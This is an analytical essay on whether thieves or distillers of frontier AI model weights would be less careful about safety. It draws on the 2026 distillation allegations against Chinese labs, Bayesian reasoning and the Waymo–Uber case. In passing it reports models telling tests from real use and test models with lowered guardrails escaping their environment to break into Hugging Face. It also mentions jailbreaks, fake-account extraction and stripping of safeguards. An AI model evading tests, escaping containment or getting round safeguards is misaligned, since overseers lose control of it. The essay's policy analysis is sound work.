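# Whether the Likely Thieves of Frontier AI Models Are Less Careful About Safety

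## What is being assumed about the thieves of AI models?

Model weight theft means copying a trained AI model's weights without permission from the organisation that built it. The weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a copy can run and alter it. Concern centres on frontier models, those at or near the highest capability at a given time, most of which are stored on the servers of a few American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 industry leaders, officials and experts to rank the most important tasks in AI security. The top-ranked task was a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI assets.

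The case for guarding model weights rests partly on the assumption that a thief, whether a Chinese company, a state agency, a criminal group or a business rival, would take less care over safety than the company it stole from. These are very different kinds of organisation, so the assumption could be true of some and false of others.

### What a thief gets

A frontier model costs a great deal to train and very little to run. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research institute RAND, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs computing power and the model's architecture, the plan for how its weights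 fit together, but may be able to work out the architecture from the weights. RAND judged that it is then "eminently feasible" to abuse the model without restrictions or monitoring.

Safeguards are the training and filters meant to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Developers train some of them into the weights, so a thief copies those along with the model and can then retrain it to remove them. The rest are separate software that screens what users type and what the model answers, and this software stays on the developer's machines. A stolen model therefore starts out with fewer safeguards than it had before the theft, even if the thief has made no decision about safety.

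Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, is easy to confuse with theft. It copies the model's behaviour without taking its weights, and the company that does it ends up with its own model and has to decide which safeguards to build into it. RAND lists distillation as a separate kind of attack. American politicians increasingly use the language of theft to describe it, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) alleged in a joint report that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities "extracted from American models".

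People can also get model weights lawfully. Some developers, including Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, have published open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Someone who downloads such a model can strip its safeguards just as a thief could. But a developer that plans to publish can prepare for this by filtering dangerous material out of the training data, or by deliberately retraining the model to be harmful and testing how dangerous it becomes. OpenAI did the latter before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, and reported that the retrained versions stayed below its thresholds for high capability. A developer that expects to keep its weights private has less reason to take these precautions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes these practices and concludes that stolen closed models would pose much the same risks as open-weight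 ones, "but potentially without any of the mitigations".

They also put the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the best open-weight ones. A thief gains only that lead, since less capable models are already free to download. Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short and admittedly hasty list of motives, argues that if open-weight models trail by only a couple of months, stolen frontier weights have little marginal value.

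### The assumption, stated carefully and otherwise

The most careful published version of the assumption is a single sentence in the *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by more than 100 experts with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations. In a passage on securing model weights, Bengio and colleagues write that malicious actors with a stolen model "would not face the reputational, legal, or commercial constraints" that now give frontier companies a reason to deploy their models safely.

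In this sentence, Bengio and colleagues are writing only about actors who are already malicious. They claim that one set of reasons for taking care would be absent, which leaves open whether the thief has others. A Chinese AI company has customers, a reputation and a regulator of its own. Extending the claim to such a company would require showing that those pressures are weaker than the ones on American companies, or that they would not apply to a stolen model. Bengio and colleagues do not attempt to show either.

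Other sources word the claim less carefully. *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, a July 2026 issue of the weekly AI newsletter Transformer, states without qualification that Chinese companies have "much worse safety practices than their American counterparts". It mentions this in passing to support restricting chip sales, and the claim concerns Chinese developers in general rather than thieves.

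Some arguments for guarding weights do not assume that thieves would be less careful about safety. In autumn 2026 Ro Khanna, the congressman for Silicon Valley and the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask what attempts to steal their weights they knew of. *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report by Alper, quotes the letters, in which Khanna warned that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger all of humanity and that theft by China could wipe out the American lead in AI with one click. The second warning does not depend on how careful the Chinese engineers who received the weights would be.

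### Who could steal weights, and who has

RAND sorted possible attackers into five classes by what it calls operational capacity, meaning the people, time and money behind one operation. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) applies the same scale in extending the work from model weights to research know-how.

| Class | What one operation can draw on | Typical attackers |
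|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security skill, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; good groups on low-priority targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an insider with fewer means but real access | Criminal hacker groups, well-resourced terrorist organisations, disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
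| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources | Leading state-sponsored groups, many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of the public state of the art, several years, up to $1 billion | The few operations that the most capable states put first |

The scale ranks attackers by means and doesn't cover how they would treat a model once they had it. It is still relevant because a company's security affects which attackers could steal its model. Bengio and colleagues note that some developers commit to protecting their weights against crime syndicates and insiders, the third class on the scale. If they succeed, most criminals and business rivals will be unable to steal the weights, and the likely thieves will be states. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each mount operations of the fourth class more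 than 100 times a year. As security improves, the assumption about thieves therefore becomes more a claim about intelligence agencies and whoever they pass the weights to.

Chinese AI companies are not a separate class of thief. Such a company might receive weights from its government or recruit an insider, who already has the credentials an outside hacker must obtain. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme on tampered models, describes the closest known example, in which the Justice Department charged a Chinese national living in California with stealing AI trade secrets from Google, his employer, to start his own AI company in China. Trade secrets are similar in value to weights, but the charge, as the report describes it, was not for copying a model.

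Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted "at least one known case (and arguably two)" in which a leading model leaked and could not be recalled, citing press reports about a Meta model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. The two counts are compatible if leaks don't count as thefts. Alper reported in autumn 2026 that few cases were known of malicious actors stealing weights, but added no documented theft of a frontier model. The House committee's accusation in November 2026 was again about extracted capabilities, not stolen weights.

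I don't find this very reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

As a result, nobody outside government can point to a thief running a stolen frontier model and describe how careful that thief was. The evidence has to come instead from how each kind of actor treats the models it already has and how it has handled other dangerous or stolen technology.

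### Careless or hostile

Safety practice is what an organisation does to prevent harm from its models, and an organisation can do some parts of it well and others badly. Safeguards against misuse are the easiest part to compare, because an outsider with access to a model can send it harmful requests and count the refusals.

Testing for loss of control, in which a model acts against its operators' intentions in ways they cannot readily stop, is harder. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so passing a test is weaker evidence than it used to be. A thief also cannot simply rely on the original developer's results, since a retrained model may behave differently from the one the developer tested.

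Containment and monitoring depend entirely on whoever operates the copy, since they cover where a model runs, what it can reach and who watches it. Theft most directly damages incident reporting. Companies that signed the European Union's code of practice for AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have committed to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A thief could keep honest internal records of its accidents, but it could hardly file such a report without admitting to the theft.

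An organisation may do badly on these measures because it is careless or because it wants to cause harm. Bengio and colleagues draw a similar line between risks from malfunctions and risks from malicious use. A hostile intelligence agency could be careful, running a stolen model on an isolated network, logging every action and testing each new version before using it to break into foreign power stations. A well-meaning start-up could be careless and give a barely tested model free access to the internet. Weak safeguards alone do not show whether an organisation is careless or hostile, since a criminal who strips out a model's refusals does so on purpose.

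Whether a state is careless or hostile affects which policies would work. Shared testing methods or a hotline for accidents might help with a careless state, but a hostile one could take the help and carry on as before.

### Character, pressure and the baseline

The assumption could be true for either of two reasons. People and organisations willing to break into a company's servers may be more reckless than the average operator of a model, which would be a selection effect (a difference that arises from who ends up in the group). Alternatively, theft may make ordinary engineers less careful, because they might cut corners once no customer, court or journalist can see what they are doing. Bengio and colleagues rely on the second explanation.

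If thieves are careless because of their character, a reckless organisation would be just as dangerous with a model it had bought or built. If pressure makes them careless, the same concern applies to any secret programme, including one that a Western government runs with weights it obtained legally.

Secrecy can also give a thief a reason to be careful. A state that served a stolen model to the public would risk exposure because, as Banerjee points out, the original developer could have trained the model to give a hidden response to a secret passphrase, and could use it to check whether the model was its own. That gives the thief a motive to keep the model contained, though not to test it well. Banerjee also doubts that a state thief could make money from public access, because it would lack the chips and scale. He sees more value in stealing an unreleased model that speeds up AI research.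 A thief with that aim would use the model privately, so losing control of it would matter far more than whether it refused harmful requests from strangers.

"Less careful" also needs a baseline, which is the actual safety practice of the developer or country from which a model would be stolen. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. These are policies on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it does when it finds them. They are a poor substitute for evidence of actual practice because they record what a company intends to do. In July 2026, according to Business Standard's *AI models breached Hugging Face's system during capability test*, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing with lowered guardrails had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

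The right baseline also depends on the question. The company that was robbed is the right baseline for judging whether a particular theft would make an accident more likely. Judging whether AI is safer under Western leadership instead requires comparing what a Chinese ministry or army would do with a frontier model to what its American counterpart would do with the same one.

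## Does willingness to steal predict carelessness about safety?

On its own, the theft of a frontier model's weights is evidence that the thief will be careless with the model only if careless organisations steal more often than careful ones. If both steal equally often, the theft is no evidence about care, however wrong it was.

### Working it through with numbers

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, lets us quantify this comparison. The odds that an organisation is careless, given that it has stolen a model, equal the odds before we knew of the theft multiplied by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is the rate at which careless organisations steal divided by the rate at which careful ones do.

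Suppose an organisation has a 50% chance of being careless about safety, which is odds of 1:1. If careless organisations steal twice as often as careful ones, learning that this one steals raises the odds to 2:1, a probability of 67%. If the organisation is a state, and 95% of careless states and 90% of careful ones spy, the ratio is about 1.06, and learning that it spies raises the probability only to 51%. Careless organisations would have to steal nine times as often as careful ones for theft to raise the probability to 90%.

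| Careless actors that steal | Careful actors that steal | Chance of carelessness, given a theft | Chance of carelessness, given no theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 67% | 36% |
| 95% | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |

The rates are hypothetical. In the middle row, nearly every state spies, so catching one spying is almost no evidence about how careful it is, but a state that held back would look noticeably more careful than average.

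The starting probability matters too. With a ratio of two, a 20% chance that an organisation is careless rises to 33%, and an 80% chance rises to 89%. Anyone with good direct evidence of how an organisation treats its own models should therefore rely mostly on that evidence and adjust only a little for the theft.

Careless groups may also be less likely to succeed when they try to steal weights, because copying a frontier model from a well-defended company probably takes patience and discipline. If they try twice as often as careful groups but each attempt is a third as likely to succeed, they succeed two thirds as often overall. A successful theft would then lower the chance that the group is careless from 50% to 40%.

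That only helps if thieves who are disciplined about stealing are also careful about safety, which is doubtful. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes two very different thieves who used the company's Claude models. One, a group Anthropic linked to Russian state espionage, had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild the malware until they no longer did. The other, a French-speaking criminal and suspected affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters, left his or her own server address and several access tokens exposed. The Russian group would probably be better at keeping a stolen model hidden, but its methods don't show whether it would test the model for dangerous behaviour, because they were all aimed at avoiding detection.

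### Does misconduct carry over?

Research on individuals gives some idea of whether a ratio of two is realistic. In *Personal Infidelity and Professional Conduct in 4 Settings*, Griffin, Kruger and Maturana (2019) used customer records from Ashley Madison, a dating website for married people looking for affairs. Hackers had put the records online in 2015. According to UT Austin's *Marital Infidelity and Professional Misconduct Linked, Study Shows*, they covered 36 million accounts, of which 1 million belonged to paying users in the United States. The researchers looked for police officers, financial advisers, white-collar criminals and senior executives among the customers, and checked them against public records of misconduct.

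Treasury & Risk (2019), a trade magazine, reports that the four groups contained 11,000 people and that the site's customers were more than twice as likely as a control group to have violated professional codes of conduct. In their working-paper abstract, Griffin and colleagues instead compare rates of site use, and report that financial advisers with a record of misconduct, and defendants in white-collar cases brought by the US financial regulator, were twice as likely to use the site. This is a likelihood ratio of two, as in the top row of the table.

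The effect is real, but when misconduct is rare, most of the site's users will have no misconduct record even at twice the usual rate. If 5 in 100 advisers had a record, learning that an adviser used the site would raise the chance that they had one to about 10 in 100. The study also shows only a correlation, and it covers only infidelity that hackers exposed and misconduct that someone caught.

The bigger problem is that carelessness is a different kind of behaviour from cheating. Griffin told Treasury & Risk that "cheating in one context carries over to cheating in others", and having an affair and defrauding a client both involve deceiving someone for one's own benefit. But releasing a poorly tested model is often an omission, and the people responsible may sincerely believe the model is safe. Someone who cheats on a spouse might still handle a loaded gun carefully. The ratio for theft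 and carelessness could therefore be well under two, even for individuals.

The link is even weaker for companies, since the employees who take a rival's secrets may have nothing to do with testing the product. Theft could still predict carelessness if the same executives approve the theft and set the safety budget. Uber's self-driving car programme faced both a trade-secrets lawsuit from Waymo and a fatal crash, but one company can't show how often the two go together.

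It is hard to see how anyone could estimate the ratio for states. Only a handful can carry out the most demanding operations, far too few for a study like the one on Ashley Madison customers. The spies who stole the weights and the engineers who ran them would also usually work for different people, so a finding about personal character would hardly apply to states.

### Spying as ordinary state business

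States also don't regard their own espionage as misconduct. Most, including democracies, forbid foreigners to spy on them but authorise their own agencies to spy abroad. The American National Security Agency (NSA) and Britain's GCHQ, for example, both collect foreign communications under laws passed by their legislatures. An intelligence officer who steals a file from a foreign company is following orders and probably breaking no law at home. The cheating adviser in Griffin's sample, by contrast, broke the rules of his own profession, which might point to a general disregard for rules.

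Governments distinguish between kinds of spying, which partly answers the question. American officials have long said that the United States spies for national security but does not steal trade secrets to help its own companies compete. If careful states do refrain from commercial theft, then giving stolen weights to a domestic AI company would be better evidence of carelessness than espionage in general. But frontier weights have both military and commercial uses, so a government that stole them could easily justify the theft on national security grounds.

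Being behind is another reason to steal that has nothing to do with character, since the country in second place has much more to gain from copying models than the leader does. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an article in favour of sanctions, puts Chinese models about seven months behind the American frontier on average since 2023. It also cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, in which the United States had about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China had 14%. Given those gaps, one would expect Chinese actors to copy more even if they were exactly as careful as Americans.

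So for states the ratio is probably much closer to one than to two. It would still be alarming if a state stole weights, but mostly because of what it might want to do with them.

### The distillation allegations of 2026

The closest thing to a test is a series of accusations that Chinese companies distilled American models on a huge scale. Distillation doesn't take a model's weights, and it may not legally be theft. Just Security calls it a "novel question" whether systematically extracted outputs count as trade secrets. The accusations are still relevant because the companies allegedly used fake accounts to get the outputs, and the accusers say the resulting models are less safe.

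In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (23 February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic described its evidence in some detail but did not publish the records. It said it had matched internet addresses and payment patterns, traced DeepSeek accounts to particular researchers, and found request data that fitted the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also said that when it released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic there within 24 hours.

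Other companies reported similar things. According to Just Security, OpenAI told the House select committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to get around OpenAI's access restrictions, and Google described attempts to extract capabilities from its Gemini models.

The White House followed on 23 April with a memo to federal agencies from Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he accused mostly China-based actors of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions) to extract capabilities. He named no specific Chinese models, according to The Decoder's *Trump science advisor says Chinese actors are copying American AI*, so outsiders could not test the accusation.

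The most specific accusation came on 8 September, in a joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". It lists which American models each company allegedly used and for what. Moonshot, for instance, allegedly trained its Kimi K3 model on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

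These lists are detailed, but the agencies showed no logs or documents to support them, and parts are puzzling. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek distilled a dozen or so models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1. Perhaps the agencies meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but GPT-5 still came out after the period they gave. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that anyone can use without a fake account.

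Even so, the campaigns probably happened. Several American companies independently reported the same pattern, and Anthropic's account is specific enough that it would embarrass the company if it were false. There is much less evidence that the copies lost their safeguards.

### Did the copies lose their safeguards?

Anthropic first wrote that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards", then made a weaker claim a few lines later, that they are "unlikely to retain" them. It did not report testing any of the models.

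Kratsios wrote that distillation campaigns "allow those actors to deliberately strip security protocols from the resulting models", as quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. He added that they could also undo mechanisms that keep models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", a political aim of the Trump administration that has little to do with preventing accidents. His claim was about what distillation makes possible, but The Decoder reported it as a claim about what the actors do. Just Security makes a similar shift, first saying that distillation "can erode safety alignment" and later that extracted capabilities are "stripped of their safety constraints in the process".

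In the September advisory's executive summary, "safeguards" means the American companies' defences against unwanted customers. The NSA, CISA and FBI wrote there that Chinese companies use "transfer stations", a grey market of resold access, to get past regional restrictions and "evade safeguards". In the summary, the agencies complain about lost technological leadership and make no claim about what the copied models will refuse to do.

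Safeguards probably copy badly. A model trained on Claude's answers learns what is in those answers, and Claude only refuses when somebody asks for something harmful. In the campaigns Anthropic described, the requests were mostly for coding, reasoning and the use of software tools. A model trained on those answers would learn a lot of programming skill and very few refusals. It also wouldn't come with Anthropic's separate filters.

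"Strip" is therefore a misleading word, because the new model never had Claude's safeguards. The distillation doesn't settle whether the developer trains in other safeguards, which depends on that company's safety practice.

A company can copy capabilities and still put work into restrictions. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's accounts asked Claude to write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably to train DeepSeek's own models to steer away from those topics. So DeepSeek apparently did care about what its model would say when it had a strong reason to, and the Chinese government gives it one for political speech. This doesn't show whether DeepSeek is under equal pressure to address biological weapons or loss of control.

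Showing that distillation goes with carelessness would require comparing the safety practices of companies that did it with those of similar companies that didn't. The three sets of allegations contain no such comparison, and it would be hard to make within China. The agencies describe distillation as the strategy of "the China-based AI sector". According to ThePrint, Anthropic counted seven Chinese labs in its own September report, including Xiaomi, which is not one of the agencies' six. If nearly every leading Chinese developer distils American models, we can't use the practice to tell which of them are careful about safety.

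### China's reply, and the same question put to American companies

The Chinese government denied the accusations and defended distillation. In April its embassy called the White House's claims "pure slander", as PC Gamer reported. On 9 September the Commerce Ministry called the advisory "baseless and without legal basis", in a statement translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of double standards. The statement does not address whether the copied models have adequate safeguards.

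DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose report Broadband Breakfast published as *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The state newspaper Global Times complained in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that the agencies had "provided no evidence". That complaint is fair if evidence means records that an outsider could check, but too strong if detailed allegations count.

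The charge of double standards is partly right. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) relays a South China Morning Post report that Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used models including Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model, Inkling. The technique was much the same as in the distillation attacks, but Moonshot had published K2.5's weights, so Thinking Machines had no need to disguise itself. A Chinese company that wants Claude's answers can't buy them from Anthropic, which does not sell access in China. Some of the difference in rule-breaking therefore arises because Chinese companies face access restrictions that Thinking Machines did not.

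Nobody forced the accused Chinese companies to run thousands of fake accounts, and a company that ignores contract terms when it expects no penalty might treat voluntary safety commitments the same way. This is probably the best argument for treating the allegations as evidence of carelessness about safety, but it applies to American developers too. Just Security concedes that they trained their models on data scraped from the internet, in ways that may often have broken rules, and Tom's Hardware mentions pirated books. If taking other people's work without permission is a sign of carelessness, it counts against both sides, and the likelihood ratio depends only on how much more of it the Chinese companies did.

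## What does the Waymo–Uber case show?

In August 2016 Uber bought a start-up whose founder had taken thousands of confidential files from Google's self-driving car project. Nineteen months later, one of Uber's test cars killed a pedestrian, and federal investigators blamed the death partly on Uber's poor safety culture. This appears to be an example of theft predicting carelessness. The case is unusually well documented because a court examined the theft and a federal agency investigated the crash.

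### The stolen files

Anthony Levandowski led work at Google on lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light. Google's self-driving car project became a separate company, Waymo, in December 2016. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiff's Motion* (2017), written by Judge William Alsup, describes how Levandowski left Google. On 11 December 2015 he downloaded over 14,000 files from a password-protected server. Three days later he attached a portable storage device to his work laptop for about eight hours, and on 18 December he wiped the laptop. In January 2016 he told a colleague that he planned to "replicate" Waymo's lidar at a new company. He formed that company, Otto, on 15 January and resigned from Google without notice on 27 January.

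Uber was involved before Levandowski left Google. Its executives drew up a list of milestones for his new company, Otto, in mid-January, and by the end of the month they were exchanging confidential legal messages with his side in anticipation of a lawsuit. In August Uber bought Otto for about $680 million and put Levandowski in charge of its self-driving cars. The deal was in stock, which never paid out, according to Fortune (2020).

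Waymo sued Uber in February 2017. Levandowski refused to answer most questions, citing his right not to incriminate himself, and Uber fired him that May. The companies settled in February 2018, a few days into the trial. Gizmodo reports that Waymo's parent company received $245 million in Uber shares.

Prosecutors charged Levandowski with 33 counts of theft and attempted theft of trade secrets in August 2019, and he pleaded guilty to one. Alsup sentenced him in August 2020 to 18 months in prison but let him delay the sentence until the pandemic eased. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of it. The White House (2021) named the investor Peter Thiel among the pardon's supporters and said that Levandowski had "paid a significant price for his actions".

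### What the courts established

Levandowski admitted in his plea agreement that he took the files, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Former Uber Self-Driving Car Executive Signs Agreement To Plead Guilty To Theft*. But the count he pleaded guilty to covered only one document, a tracking file on the project's progress. He admitted that he downloaded it to benefit himself and Uber, and that he opened it after resigning. Prosecutors dropped the other 32 counts, so they never had to prove that he had stolen lidar designs. Alsup still called the theft "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen", according to the office's *Former Uber Executive Sentenced To 18 Months In Jail For Trade Secret*.

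The findings against Uber itself were provisional. Alsup made them in May 2017, on incomplete evidence, to decide whether Waymo needed protection before the trial. He found that Uber knew, or should have known, that Levandowski had the files when it hired him.

Whether Uber used the files is much less clear. BGR's *Judge Issues Injunction Against Uber In Waymo File Theft Case* quotes Alsup's finding that at least some information from them had "seeped into" Uber's lidar work. But he wrote that Waymo had traced few of its 121 claimed secrets into Uber's technology. Uber said it had searched its servers and found none of the files. Alsup was unimpressed, since Levandowski could have consulted them on his own devices and Uber could produce no policy that kept him away from its lidar designs. IT Pro's *Ex-Google engineer to plead guilty for stealing driverless car technology* reports that Uber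 revised its software as part of the settlement, which suggests some overlap but doesn't prove copying. The case settled before a jury could decide, and Uber has always denied using the files.

Uber's hiring of Levandowski is probably better evidence of its character than any use it made of Waymo's documents. Levandowski reported directly to Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive, and Fortune says Waymo's suit produced evidence that Kalanick had deceived his own board to get the deal. That makes the case different from one in which a junior engineer brings in a rival's documents without his managers noticing.

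### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own self-driving system hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, investigated the crash. Its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs the last seconds from the car's data.

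| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Switched between the same two predictions |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then moving along the next lane |
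| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; one-second braking delay began |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Delay ended; sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of where Herzberg had been, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely encountered people doing so.

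Uber added the one-second delay so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. During the delay, the software waited for the operator to act but did not warn her that it was waiting. After the delay, braking within the system's limits could no longer prevent the collision, and Uber had not designed the software to brake hard just to make a collision less severe. The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

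The Volvo also came with its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber disabled it whenever the self-driving system was on, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes weren't designed to prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements and found that its system would have avoided her in 17 and slowed the car below 10 mph in the other three. Those simulations assumed perfect sensors, but when a British research centre tested the same model on a closed course, the car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly. Uber and Volvo fixed the conflict between the two systems within nine months of the crash.

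That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. While the car was moving, she looked down towards the phone 34% of the time. Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to take notes. It removed the note-taker after giving operators a tablet that made note-taking easier, and told investigators that the change let it run more test vehicles. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. They still caught 18 operators breaking the rule on phone use between April 2017 and February 2018.

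Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety plan or safety department. Its head of operations was also its safety manager but had no experience in safety management. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's weak risk assessment and oversight as contributing factors, "all a consequence of its inadequate safety culture". It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

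This is strong evidence that Uber was careless, but the stolen files played no visible part in the crash. Waymo and Uber were fighting over lidar that each was developing in-house, but the car in Tempe used a lidar unit from an outside supplier, Velodyne. None of the NTSB's findings concerns trade secrets. Any link between the theft and the crash must therefore come from the people or the company.

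### Levandowski at Uber and at Google

Research on infidelity and professional misconduct suggests that a person who breaks one set of rules may be more willing to break others. Levandowski's own words seem to fit this pattern. In *Did Uber Steal Google's Intellectual Property?* (2018), a New Yorker article, Charles Duhigg quoted him as saying that for people whose job is to advance technology, "safety cannot be your No. 1 concern". Levandowski reasoned that leaving the car in the driveway is always safer but teaches you nothing.

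Levandowski is hard to blame for the Tempe crash because Uber fired him nearly ten months before it. Kalanick resigned in June 2017. Uber removed the second operator in September and October, after both men had left and Dara Khosrowshahi had become chief executive. The two people most responsible for the Otto deal therefore did not make that decision, which was one of the most important in the crash.

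A company's habits can outlast the executives who formed them, and Uber is unlikely to have had a proper safety plan under Levandowski and scrapped it after he left. The timing therefore weakens the case for a shared disposition but doesn't rule it out.

Google's treatment of Levandowski is a bigger problem for that explanation. Duhigg reported that in 2011 Levandowski changed the software on Google's cars so he could take them on forbidden routes. A colleague, Isaac Taylor, objected, and the two went for a drive to settle the argument. Their self-driving Prius got in the way of a Camry joining the freeway, and the Camry veered off the road. Taylor badly injured his spine. According to Duhigg, neither man went back to check on the other driver, and Google did not tell the police that a self-driving car had been involved. Levandowski kept his leadership role, and Google eventually paid him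 about $120 million in bonuses.

Duhigg relied heavily on the memories of former colleagues, some of whom may have held grudges by 2018. But if he was right, the company that Levandowski stole from had tolerated his risk-taking for years. With the theft, a reckless engineer moved from one employer to another, and it is hard to tell how much less careful the second was with him than the first. Waymo may well have been much safer than Uber by 2018, but if so, the difference must have come from changes it made after 2011, when it was rewarding the same behaviour.

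### The race with Waymo

Pressure to catch up explains more of what happened. Uber was well behind Waymo. In March 2018 the New York Times reported that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to drive 13 miles without a human taking over, while Waymo's cars in California averaged almost 5,600. The figures are not strictly comparable, because companies count these takeovers differently, but the gap is enormous. Levandowski had told Kalanick that they were in a race and that second place was only the first loser, in a text message that came out in the lawsuit.

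A company in that position has an obvious reason to hire its rival's best engineer without asking many questions about what he brings with him, and it has a reason to put one operator in each car instead of two. The braking conflict supports the same conclusion, since Uber fixed it only after it had stopped testing on public roads.

If pressure to catch up caused both the hiring and the carelessness, we would learn little from the theft about Uber's carelessness beyond what we could predict from how far behind it was. But a company that steals because it is behind would still tend to be less careful than the leader it stole from, and that is the comparison that matters to the leader.

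Cruise, the self-driving company owned by General Motors, shows that a company can be careless about safety without stealing technology. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its first written report to federal regulators, and California suspended its driverless permits that month. In November 2024, Cruise admitted in an agreement with federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation. Nobody has publicly accused Cruise of building its cars with stolen technology, but it was racing Waymo to expand in the same city.

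The comparison with Cruise also makes it harder to treat honesty as a single trait. In the trade-secrets case, Judge Alsup complained of "relentless concealment of likely probative evidence" by Uber and Levandowski. After the Tempe crash, Uber gave the NTSB a comprehensive set of data, stopped testing and commissioned an outside review. Uber was therefore more open about its crash than Cruise was, even though Cruise had no such theft in its past. Uber may have changed because it had new leadership, or because it had much less to gain from hiding things after a death.

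### Could it be a coincidence?

Uber's weak safety management may have been common in the industry. By late 2019, 62 developers had permits to test self-driving cars in California, but only 16 manufacturers and developers had sent the federal road safety regulator a voluntary assessment of their own safety. Uber sent one only after the crash. Companies that didn't file may still have had safety plans, but the low number of filings suggests that few felt much obligation to show that their testing was safe.

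The crash also involved a lot of luck. Uber's test fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. Another company with equally distracted operators and equally poor software might never have met a pedestrian at the wrong moment, and federal investigators would then not have examined its safety culture. Uber and Cruise are the obvious companies to compare because both had notorious crashes, so they are a poor sample for estimating how often theft and carelessness go together.

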